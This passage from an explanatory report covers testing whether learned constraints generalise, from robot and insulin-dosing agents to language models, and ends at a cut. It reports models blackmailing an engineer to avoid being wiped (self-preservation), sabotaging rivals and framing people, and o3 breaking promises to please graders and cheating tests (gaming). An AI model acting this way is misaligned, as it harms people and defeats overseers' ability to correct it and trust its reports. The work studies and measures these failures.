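The Half-Cheetah normally earns reward for distance covered in either direction, so it has no reason to visit any particular place. To tell the rules apart, a tester needs to place a reward at a chosen point. Suppose the experts covered the ground from 0 to 20, and the obstacle is a marker that the robot can see but could walk through. The robot starts at 10 in the first test and at 0 in the others.

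| Rule the robot follows | Reward at 5, behind the robot | Reward at −2, where no expert went | Obstacle moved to +10, reward at 15 | Obstacle removed, reward at −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay above −3 | Collects | Collects | Collects | Refuses |
| Never run backwards | Refuses | Refuses | Collects | Refuses |
| Go only where the experts went | Collects | Refuses | Collects | Refuses |
| Keep away from the obstacle | Collects | Collects | Refuses | Collects |

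No two rows are the same, so a clean set of results identifies the rule. But only one cell involves a violation of the true limit, where the robot that avoids the obstacle runs to −5 once the obstacle is gone. A tester who counted only violations would miss the other two wrong rules, which show up only when a robot refuses a reward it could safely have collected. Tests of this kind have to score unnecessary refusals too.

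Three tests would be enough to separate these four rules, since the rows still differ if either the third or the fourth test is removed. Both are worth keeping in case a robot has learned to avoid the obstacle *and* the coordinate. That robot would refuse in both tests, which none of the four rules predicts.

The results can still mislead. A robot that can't run backwards produces the same row as one that has learned not to. A limit in the wrong place can also look like a different rule. Zhang and colleagues found that one method put the Half-Cheetah's limit at −1.23. A robot that obeyed this limit would refuse the reward at −2 and pass the other three tests, just like a robot that goes only where the experts went. To tell the two apart, the tester would have to add a reward at −1.

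### Keeping the old policy or training a new one

These tests are hard to run on a finished robot because its policy usually doesn't observe the reward. If a tester moves the reward to position 5, an ordinary Half-Cheetah policy will behave exactly as before, because its inputs haven't changed. The tests work on a finished policy only if it has learned to take a target position as an input.

Inverse constraint learning produces a constraint as well as a policy, so a tester can also examine the constraint without the old policy. The tester trains a new policy in the new environment, using the new reward and the learned constraint.

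Running the finished policy in new conditions directly tests whether it complies more widely, which matters to a buyer because that policy is what they get. Training a new policy under the learned rule with a different reward is a better test of whether that rule matches the intended one, because the new reward can push the agent into places the old policy never visited.

Testing the old policy and training a new one under the learned constraint can also give opposite results for the same learner. If the learner correctly places the Half-Cheetah's limit at −3 but the robot has only ever run forwards, the old policy will look as if it follows a rule against running backwards, while a new policy will go back and collect the reward. If the learner instead places the limit at −4, the old policy won't reveal the error because it only runs forwards, but a new policy trained with a reward at −5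 will run up to a metre past the true limit.

Training a new policy lets the agent practise in the new environment, so the test can't show whether the agent would have coped without practice. The training can also fail for reasons unrelated to the constraint. The method can't be used for agents that learned from penalties, because their designer already had the true cost function and only the policy is left to test.

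### Rules about order in new environments

Cho, Jang and Park (2025) trained new policies under learned constraints on an unusually large scale. Their method, inverse logic-constraint learning (*ILCL*), infers rules about the order of events, such as "stay out of the blue region until you have reached the green one". It writes each rule as a formula that combines simple comparisons ("the distance to red is above 0.2") with operators such as *always*, *eventually* and *until*.

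A genetic algorithm searches for the formula by swapping and altering parts of a population of candidates. It favours short formulas that are satisfied by every demonstration and violated by as many of the agent's earlier runs as possible. A policy then trains under the best candidate, its runs are added to the earlier ones, and the search begins again.

| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | What changed in the test | New environments |
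|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, in two versions | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green; or visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 for each version | Number, size and position of the regions; a workspace 1.5 times as large; twice as many steps | 10 |
| Wiping | Press on the floor between two points and nowhere else | 100 | Floors with waves of various frequencies | 4 |
| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg in contact with the hole and the gripper while tilting it in | 100 | Holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees either way, instead of by at most 10; twice as many steps | 4 |

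Cho and colleagues repeated the constraint learning 10 times for navigation and 5 times for each of the other tasks. They trained a new policy for every pairing of a learned constraint with a new environment, then ran each policy 1,000 times from varied starts or goals. This gave 100,000 runs for navigation and 20,000 for each other task.

The experiments compared ILCL with five other methods. Three learn constraints on single states and actions, including Kim and colleagues' multi-task method, and two imitate the expert in stages without learning an explicit constraint. In the new environments, all five broke the true rule in more than 85% of runs, except for Hier-AIRL on the wiping task. This imitation method had a modest violation rate there, but it often got stuck at the starting point and failed to earn the task reward. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task and still earned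 high rewards, although it broke the rule in 63.3% of runs on the peg task.

The size of the gap depends partly on the choice of rules. Whether an agent may enter the blue region depends on whether it has already reached the green one, and a constraint on single states can't express this. The comparison is good evidence that a learner must be able to express the intended rule, but it doesn't show that ILCL would do better on a rule that all the methods can express.

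The inputs also made the changed conditions easier to handle. The navigation agent observes its distance from the nearest region of each colour, and the gripper's position is measured relative to the hole, so the rule can stay the same when the regions' positions or the hole's angle change. A learner that received only coordinates would have had to discover these relations. All the methods received the same inputs related to the true rule, so this doesn't favour ILCL, but it does make the 90-degree tilt a milder change than it sounds.

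Cho and colleagues also tried the peg rule on a real robot arm. After four hours of further training for each hole, the arm inserted the peg into holes tilted at 90, 60 and −25 degrees. These demonstrations show that the method can work on a physical robot, but they are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### Insulin advice for new patients

A change in dynamics can be much harder to notice than a tilted hole. Two people with diabetes may have the same glucose reading but react very differently to the same dose of insulin. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested whether agents that had learned to keep one simulated patient safe could do the same for others.

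The simulator has 30 virtual patients (ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults). Each can have type 1 diabetes with an insulin pump, type 2 with a pump or type 2 without one. Every five minutes, the agent recommends an insulin dose and a meal size, either of which may be zero. It observes 14 quantities, including a noisy glucose reading, the recent trend, the insulin still active in the body and the next scheduled meal. It doesn't observe how sensitive the patient is to insulin or how quickly the patient absorbs it.

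Kwon and colleagues trained agents with eight standard algorithms for constrained reinforcement learning. The cost function penalized glucose levels outside the safe range, with heavier penalties for low levels because they are more dangerous in the short term. For each diabetes type and age group, an agent trained on a single patient for five million steps, in one-day episodes. It then advised the other nine patients in that group for seven days without further training.

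The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). The table below gives the averages for training patients and new patients, then the gain for new patients from adding a filter on unsafe actions.

| Algorithm | Training patients | New patients | Gain from filter: type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
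| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3% | 75.2% | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 |

Seven of the eight algorithms lost between 8 and 13 percentage points of time in range on new patients. A ten-point loss means about two and a half more hours a day outside the safe range. Kwon and colleagues give a time in range above 80% and a clinical risk score below 5 as examples of what the agents should achieve. All seven algorithms met both targets on the training patients but neither on the new ones. The eighth, PCPO, had already failed in training, so its small improvement on new patients isn't evidence of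 generalisation.

Each figure averages only three training runs, and for some algorithms the results varied a lot between runs, so the ranking of the algorithms is unreliable. But the figures for seven of them fell by similar amounts, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

The filter checks the policy's recommendations before the patient receives them:

1. It takes the doses that the policy considers most promising and pairs each with every possible meal size.
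2. A separate model forecasts the patient's glucose after each combination. The model adjusts to the patient using recent readings.
3. If a forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises too close to 180, the filter makes that combination less likely.
4. If glucose is already below 60, the filter recommends carbohydrates and blocks insulin, whatever the forecast.

Between 60 and 80, the filter does not override the policy, because small forecast errors in that range made the filter repeatedly recommend rescue snacks.

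The paper's headline gain of 13% to 14% applies to type 2 patients with a pump, whose time in range rose to 95% with CPO and 93% with PPO-Lag. Across all 24 combinations in the table, the average gain is 5.6 points. The gain of 11.8 for CRPO may come from a single training run, because the reported variation is exactly zero. The filter could do little for PCPO because it mostly chooses among actions the policy already favours.

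### Missing rule or unfamiliar patient?

The drop has at least two possible explanations. The agents may not have learned to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL, only a dosing routine that happened to work for one patient. Or they may have learned the limits but misjudged how a dose would affect a different patient. Time in range can't distinguish these explanations, because staying in range is both the task and the constraint.

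Several details favour the second explanation. The safe range is the same for every patient, and the agent can see the glucose reading. The simulator also rejects any insulin dose when the reading is below 70, so lows tend to come from doses that looked reasonable an hour or two earlier. Each agent had trained on only one patient, and its policy was a small network with no memory of how the new patient had responded to earlier doses.

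Kwon and colleagues also tested a simpler filter that applies fixed rules without a forecast. For example, it blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a dose when glucose is above 250 and little insulin is active. With PPO-Lag on type 1 patients, this filter cut the rate of low-glucose events from 13.3% to 3.5%, but the rate of high-glucose events rose from 2.0% to 14.2% and time in range fell by almost six points. The forecasting filter cut the rate of low-glucose events to 4.0% with almost no increase in high-glucose events.

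This comparison isn't conclusive, because the two filters also apply different rules. Kwon and colleagues also found that adjusting the model to each patient reduced forecasting error by only 1% to 10% compared with using average settings for each diabetes type. For children with type 1 diabetes, the average error was still about 30, presumably in mg/dL, while the filter's safety margin above the clinical limit of 70 is only 10. Using forecasts at all may have helped more than adjusting them to each patient.

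A better control would measure competence and compliance separately. Competence is how well an agent can do the task within the limit when it has the true rule and knows the environment. Compliance is whether the agent being tested keeps to the limit. In the diabetes study, a tester could make two further comparisons:

1. Train the same algorithm, with the same cost function, on each new patient. If time in range returns to about 85%, the original agents' problem was the unfamiliar patient. If it stays at 75%, the new patients are simply harder to treat, and the drop says little about what the original agents learned.
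2. Keep the training patient and change the situation, for instance by starting at a glucose level of 75 or moving lunch by three hours. The agent knows this patient's responses, so a failure here would suggest that it learned a routine instead of the limits.

When a method produces an explicit constraint, the tester can split the violation rate itself. Let $T$ mean that a run breaks the true rule and $L$ that it breaks the learned one. Then

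$$P(T)=P(\text{not }L)\,P(T\mid \text{not }L)+P(L)\,P(T\mid L)$$

The first term counts runs in which the policy obeyed the learned rule but still broke the true one, so it measures errors in the learned rule. The second counts runs in which the policy failed to follow the learned rule.

Cho and colleagues report the figure needed for the first term, using one example of a learned formula for each rule. Among runs that obeyed the learned formula, 1.3% and 18.5% broke the true rule on the two navigation tasks, 0% on wiping and 11.2% on the peg task. The overall violation rate on the peg task was 63.3%. If the example is typical, errors in the formula explain at most 11 of those 63 points, and most of the rest comes from policies that didn't follow it. Cho and colleagues partly blame their training method, which lets an agent trade some violations for reward. They also note that a single bad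 step counts as a violation and that most violations on this task were slight. The 18.5% for visiting three regions in order is more worrying, because those runs obeyed the learned formula.

Running an agent that has the true constraint also helps. In Zhang and colleagues' four mazes, a planner with the true map still broke the limit in 0% to 6.0% of time steps, depending on the maze. In the maze with the 6.0% rate, the map learned by their own method led to violations in 9.3% of steps, so most of those violations would probably have happened even with the true map.

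### How many environments are enough

Suppose an agent completes $n$ independent runs without a violation. If its true violation rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to one in twenty:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

| Independent trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
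| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, GACL and VICRL each had no violations in 100 runs on the Half-Cheetah. If those runs were independent, the true violation rate on that track could still be about 3%. But all the runs took place on one track, so they count as only one trial when judging performance on other tracks, and one success is compatible with failure on 95% of tracks.

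To test whether a constraint generalises across environments, the tester has to count environments rather than runs. She can first define failure, for example as a violation rate above 5% in a given environment, and then use many runs to classify each environment accurately. If none of 10 environments fails, up to 26% of similar environments could still fail, at 95% confidence. One failure among the 10 would raise that bound to 39%. With four environments, as in the wiping and peg tasks, the bound would be 53% even if none failed.

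More runs in the same environments help less than they seem to. With $k$ environments, $m$ runs in each, and a correlation $\rho$ between the outcomes of two runs in the same environment, the runs are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{km}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Each of Cho and colleagues' learned navigation constraints went through 10,000 runs, 1,000 in each of 10 environments. If $\rho$ were 0.1, those runs would carry as much information about new environments as 99 independent ones. If it were 0.5, they would be worth only 20.

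Testing in more environments takes a long time when each needs a new policy. The real robot arm needed four hours of training per hole, so 59 holes would take almost ten days of continuous training. Running an existing policy in 59 simulated environments takes far less time, which is a good reason to start there.

The bounds also assume that the tester draws environments at random from the range the claim covers. Cho and colleagues chose their four tilt angles rather than drawing them at random, so the bounds don't directly apply to their results. Kwon and colleagues' nine new patients per age group are closer to a random sample, but a perfect result on nine patients would still have left a bound of 28%.

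Rejecting a rival rule takes far fewer trials than estimating how often an agent will fail. If a robot turns round at x = 10 and runs back to 5 for a reward, that single run rules out "never run backwards" as the rule it follows. Testers can therefore use a few carefully chosen environments to find out which rule an agent follows, and a large random sample to estimate its failure rate.

### When a shift is unfair

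Some shifts create tests that no agent could have passed. In the simplest case, no agent could comply with the constraint, as with the limit of 35 metres per second that Liu and colleagues rejected for their highway task. An agent given the true rule will also fail such a test, so running such an agent is a quick way to find the scenarios to remove.

A test can also be unfair because training didn't settle the right answer. If the obstacle stood at −3 in every demonstration, a robot that stops when somebody moves the obstacle to +10 has chosen one of two reasonable interpretations. It is useful to learn which one the robot chose, but it would be odd to penalize that choice unless some demonstrations had the obstacle elsewhere.

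Placing the reward at 5 is a fair test only if at least one expert ran backwards in training. Placing it at −2 is harder to justify, because safe demonstrations can never rule out the rule "go only where the experts went". The designer has to specify in advance how to choose between constraints that fit the demonstrations, for example by asking for the smallest one that explains them. An agent trained by penalties doesn't have this problem, because it can visit −2 during training and find that there is no penalty.

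Whether a test is fair also depends on the claim it is used to support. Kwon and colleagues' agents trained on one patient, couldn't observe insulin sensitivity and had no memory from which to infer it, so it would be unfair to conclude from the results that the agents hadn't learned the safe range. But the test is a fair way to judge whether they should advise new patients, because a clinic can't choose patients who respond to insulin like the one in the training data.

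## Testing rules trained into language models

A rule for a language model is usually written in words, such as "do not deceive the user", and no simulator detects when a reply breaks the rule. The checks used on robots still apply, with conversations instead of tracks and mazes. They are easiest to run when the rule is simple enough for a short program to check whether a reply follows it.

### New constraints of a familiar kind

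People often attach constraints to a request, such as "answer in at most five sentences". IFEval, a popular test of whether models obey such constraints, has 25 constraint templates, and a few lines of code check each one. By 2025 the test was close to saturation, with many models, including some very small ones, scoring above 80%.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced a second test, IFBench, which combines 58 new constraints with 300 real user requests. One constraint requires the response to contain two statements for every question. The task and the scoring stayed the same, so a model that had learned to obey constraints in general should have done reasonably well. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two leading models of the time, scored below 50%. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on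 IFBench.

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit the 25 old constraints. They are probably right, but the drop in scores on the new constraints overstates the overfitting, because they chose those constraints partly for their difficulty. Even a model that follows every instruction it can would score lower on harder ones.

Another of their experiments avoids this confusion. Many templates contain a number, as in "at most N sentences". They trained one version of a model with numbers from the test's range and another with numbers outside it, for example 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. The version trained outside the range consistently did worse. The test was the same for both, so its difficulty can't explain the gap. A model trained only on limits of 20 sentences or more can earn its reward by writing replies of ordinary length, but those replies would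 usually break a limit of three sentences.

### What more varied constraints change

Pyatkin and colleagues also wrote 29 training constraints, none of which appears in IFBench. They used reinforcement learning to train models on these and the 25 old ones, giving a reward for each constraint that was satisfied according to the checking code.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 before this training | 81.1% | 25.5% |
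| Tülu 3 after it | 92.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) after it | 87.8% | 53.7% |

The table uses an earlier version of Tülu 3 than the released one, so its scores before training are slightly lower. It gained 19 points on IFBench without training on any of the 58 constraints, so part of what it learned carries over. Training on more of the old constraints raised IFEval scores but made much less difference on IFBench. Using a wider range of numbers in the templates worked about as well as using the test's own range, and often better. Training on up to five or six constraints per request also helped, although the tests never combine more than three.

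The training also lowered the quality of replies, which neither score measures. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, the trained models tend to satisfy the constraint but write a worse recipe. Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval, a test of the general quality of replies, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The reward depended only on satisfying the constraints, so this result resembles that of the robots that stayed behind the line and earned almost no reward. Pyatkin and colleagues suggest adding a reward for the quality of the reply.

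All these scores are from 2025 models, and far more capable ones have appeared since. A high IFBench score from a current model would also be weaker evidence than one from July 2025, because the constraints and the code that checks them have been public since then and developers can train on them. To repeat the experiment, a tester has to write new constraints.

### Training on the test and training on advice

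No short program can check a rule such as "do not harm people to reach your goal". *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to train this kind of rule. In one fictional test scenario, an AI agent reading a company's email learns that a man is about to wipe the agent and that he is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him. A second scenario gave the agent a chance to sabotage a rival system's research, and a third gave it a chance to frame someone for a crime. Averaged over the three scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs.

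They began by training the model on scenarios much like the test. Claude wrote thousands of scenarios in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, and a filter kept only the transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Training on about 10,000 such transcripts made surprisingly little difference. Next they had the model write its responses under an extra instruction, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted the instruction before training. These responses more often discussed why the unethical option was wrong, whereas the earlier ones had tended to ignore that option.

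In the third dataset, which contained no scenes of this kind, a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The assistant answers in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document describing how the model should behave and why. In the table below, a token is a word or part of a word.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct on the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
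| Scenes like the test, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenes like the test, with reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice set performed as well as the largest set of test-like scenes, with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also had the best overall result on a separate automated audit that covers a wider range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues report that training directly on test-like scenes did not reduce misconduct on such held-out audits.

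Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenes like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from those scenes, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. This training made the test less useful for finding problems but did not remove most of them.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which hints at what the model had learned. Changing the name is like repainting the robot's obstacle, since a rule against sabotage should apply whatever the agent is called. Kutasov and colleagues think the model's safety training, mostly ordinary chat, did not prepare it to act as an agent, so its behavior reverted to patterns learned from stories about AI. Consistent with this explanation, training on documents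 about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in another set of experimental models.

### Why unlike training data makes better evidence

A model that passes the blackmail test after training on similar scenes may have learned that it shouldn't harm people to achieve its goals. Or it may have learned only a much narrower rule, such as "when an email reveals a secret about the person who is about to shut you down, don't use it". A model that had learned either rule would pass, so passing is not evidence for one over the other.

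Bayes' rule puts a number on this. Let "broad" be the intended rule and "narrow" a rule that covers only situations like those in training:

$$\frac{P(\text{broad}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{narrow}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{broad})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{narrow})}\times\frac{P(\text{broad})}{P(\text{narrow})}$$

Suppose a model that learned the broad rule passes a test 95% of the time. If a model that learned a narrow rule from scenes like those in the test also passes 95% of the time, a pass doesn't change the odds between the two rules. But there is no particular reason to expect a model that learned only to give users careful advice to behave well when the model itself is under threat. If it passes a test of that situation 20% of the time, and the model with the broad rule still passes 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds in favour of the broad rule by 4.75.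 These percentages are invented, but a pass favours the broad rule whenever the narrow rule makes passing less likely.

The argument is weaker if the training data resemble the test scenarios more than they appear to. In the advice set, a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, while in the tests the model faces the dilemma and has to act. But Kutasov and colleagues designed the advice set around users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or undermining oversight, and the test scenarios share this theme. Passing the tests therefore shows transfer from advising to acting, but is weaker evidence about misconduct with other themes.

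### What the advice experiment leaves open

The advice set also differs from the other sets in the quality of its responses. Claude reviewed each conversation next to the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misconduct rose from about 1% to 19%, slightly worse than the 15% from plain test-like scenes. Training on situations unlike the test therefore achieved very little without the rewritten answers. Measuring how much the change of situation contributed would require applying the same rewriting to the test-like scenes and comparing the two sets at equal size.

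The team also used the three scenarios to choose among many variants of its datasets, so the chosen variant may work slightly better on those scenarios than on misconduct in general. The separate audit is therefore better evidence, although it also covers a limited list of failures.

The results also do not show why the model behaves well. It may have adopted the reasons in its training data, or it may have learned to give answers that score well on ethics tests, perhaps because it recognises them as tests. Kutasov and colleagues found that models which recalled the constitution more accurately also gave better answers to open questions about their values and did better on the blackmail test, so they were not just reciting. But models answered differently when asked what they themselves think than when asked what Claude thinks, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

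They don't claim to have solved the problem, and other work at Anthropic is a reason for caution. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts, and mentions later incidents in which Claude models attacked real computer systems.

### Choosing a held-out test

If similarity between training and test weakens the evidence, researchers have to decide how different the test should be. This mattered in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) because AI agents did the training. The agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix ten faults in small open models, such as deception and caving in to users. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault, and they kept trying new training methods for up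 to two days. Agents that can run hundreds of experiments against a score are likely to find shortcuts that raise it without fixing the fault, so the study held out one more benchmark for each fault and did not tell the agents about it.

The held-out benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the visible benchmarks, because a fix for one mechanism may not work on another. For example, lying under pressure and lying on instruction are both deception, but if a model trained not to lie under pressure still lies on instruction, that doesn't show the training was superficial. The held-out benchmark also had to differ in scenario, domain or format, so that memorising the visible kind of material would not help.

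| What is new | Visible benchmarks | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Seeking power in a set of text-adventure games | Seeking power in other games of the same collection |
| Domain | Checking claims against source documents | Checking whether a summary is consistent |
| Format | Resisting instructions hidden in a text | Resisting them as an agent that uses tools |

A new scenario is the weakest of these changes. A model that has learned to pick the more modest option in one kind of text adventure can do the same in another game of that kind, even if it would seek power elsewhere. A new format rules out more rival rules. A change is a good test if it separates the intended rule from the most plausible rival, so the choice of change depends on the rival.

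Chen and colleagues also screened every benchmark before using it. They read about 25 questions and 25 model responses to check that the answer key was right and that the model was showing the fault rather than misunderstanding the task. The untrained model had to score between 5% and 90%, because a benchmark it already passes leaves nothing to improve and one it always fails may require an ability it lacks.

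For each fault, the method that scored best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark, in all ten cases. Improvements carried over poorly in a side experiment where a team of agents saw only one benchmark for hidden instructions. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score on that benchmark, but only 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same fault and −11.9% on a third, where training had made the model worse. In a similar experiment on harmful requests, some methods gained simply by refusing more, and the improvements again failed to carry over.

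Past some point, higher visible scores also stopped being informative. For two of the faults, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, using conversations that another model improvised. On deception, where lower scores are better, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-leaderboard method 5.4 and the winner 5.7. They audited only four methods per fault, so they can't tell whether the benefit had levelled off.

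The researchers used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to audit. They acknowledge that this made the benchmark part of the selection process for that method, and they treat the audit as the real test. A separate final test would also help with any rule of conduct, because once a developer has used a test to choose between models, the chosen model's score on it is likely to be too high.

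### How many unseen rules a test needs

IFBench tests models on rules held out of training, rather than on new examples of rules they have practised. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, build a theory around this kind of split. They describe what a designer wants as a large population of specific requirements, each with a limit on acceptable failure in the situations it covers. For example, a self-driving car should imitate human drivers on ordinary roads and also avoid rare hazards, and excelling at the first should not make up for failing at the second.

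They ask how many requirements a tester must draw at random to estimate how much worse a trained model does on the whole population than on the requirements it trained on. Each requirement scores zero if the model stays within its limit, and otherwise the square of the excess, on a scale where losses run from 0 to 1. To estimate the difference to within $\varepsilon$, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of being wrong, it is enough to draw

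$$N=\left\lceil\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\right\rceil$$

new requirements with $1/\varepsilon$ examples each, plus as many examples from the training requirements. For an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, that means 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 examples in all. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer may do in practice.

IFBench's 58 constraints look few by comparison. A model that obeyed all 58 every time could still fail about 5% of similar constraints, by the same calculation as for the robots' test environments. That calculation assumes a random sample, but Pyatkin and colleagues picked constraints that a program could check and that models would find hard. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to write requirements that capture what people want, which is most of the difficulty for rules of conduct.

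### When correct examples teach the wrong rule

Although transfer to new situations is welcome when a model has learned the right rule, it does harm when the training examples fit a broader rule than the one intended. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on examples that were all appropriate in their own setting, then asked them about related settings in which the same behaviour is wrong. Another language model judged the replies, and the table gives the range across the four models of the share judged misaligned.

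| Behaviour in training | Questions in the test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Fairness between men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of app users and others | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Describing animals and soldiers taking physical risks | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

A filter that checks each training example for bad advice would not flag these datasets, because no example contains any. The datasets lack examples that would distinguish between similar rules. "Keep the data" and "keep the data unless it would violate somebody's privacy" fit every conversation about research data equally well, just as limits at −2 and −3 both fit demonstrations that never go further back than −2.

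Broad safety tests barely detected the change, so a developer who ran only those would have missed it. Mixing in general safety examples didn't reliably help, even when they outnumbered the original training examples four to one. But 50 good examples from the affected setting were enough to bring privacy failures back to roughly their original level. To use this remedy, developers have to know which setting is affected, and Bakman and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to find out in advance.

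The test questions resemble the training questions by design, so the failure rates don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary training. Rewording the questions reduced the failures but didn't eliminate them. The effect also appeared when models were trained on 391 examples of comparing options and picking one, taken from Dolly, an existing public dataset. These models were more willing to pick between groups of people, for instance when asked which job applicants are likely to be unreliable, than models trained on 391 random examples from the same dataset.

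Held-out tests should therefore include situations similar to the training data as well as distant ones. Distant situations show whether the model applies a good rule broadly enough, but a rule applied too broadly is likely to do damage in situations similar to the training data.

### A rule that passes every graded test

Each rival rule discussed so far fails in some situation that a tester can check. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores each reply. A model trained this way could learn the rule "do what the grader rewards". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term reward-seeking for behaviour that depends on the model's beliefs about what its grader rewards.

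A model that follows the rule "do whatever the grader will reward" is honest wherever the grader rewards honesty. New scenarios, domains and formats don't expose this rule, because each has its own grader. If the test's grader always rewards the intended behaviour and the model correctly predicts what it rewards, this rule and the intended one produce the same behaviour, so a test of any size will find no violations.

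The difference would matter when no grader checks the model's work, or when the grader makes mistakes. In the second case, a reward-seeking model may write incorrect code that looks correct to the grader.

Models sometimes write down their reasoning about the grader. On tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out this reasoning, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took the action aimed at pleasing it in 39% to 42%. But a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it, and what it writes often doesn't match what it then does. Højmark and colleagues therefore test whether the model's behaviour changes when that belief changes.

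### Giving a model conflicting beliefs

The obvious method would be to tell the model in its instructions what the grader prefers. A capable model may not believe such a statement, or may take it for a test and act as it thinks a good model should. Højmark and colleagues change the belief by further training instead:

1. They generate a large set of documents which state that the grader rewards one thing and that some other authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite.
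2. They generate a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They train one copy of the model on each set.
4. They give both copies the same task, which mentions neither preference, and compare what they do.

In one task, the model has made an explicit promise to be honest and can finish a piece of coding work only by breaking it. The rules it might have learned predict different results:

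| Rule the model follows | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the work finished |
|---|---|---|
| Keep promises | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Do what the leaders want | Keeps it | Breaks it |
| Do what the grader rewards | Breaks it | Keeps it |

They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, respectively. Both versions lean towards the third row of the table, the late one very strongly.

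The gap between the percentages is easier to interpret than the percentages themselves. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing hardly changed the rate. In the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they all discuss honesty and so make it more salient. Comparing the two copies removes most of this effect, since honesty came up equally often in both sets.

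A second set of experiments used trivial preferences, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its behaviour changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so later versions had probably not just become more responsive to documents of any kind. The method also detected a known fault in a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. Its average shift towards the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the ordinary version.

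These results may not apply to the released o3, which had safety training that the tested versions lacked. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as something that can vary with the task, so a model might seek reward when writing code but not in conversation. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always have this effect. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. That was one person's course project, and it doesn't show whether the different result came from the model, the amount of training or some detail of the method.

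### Does varied training make this worse?

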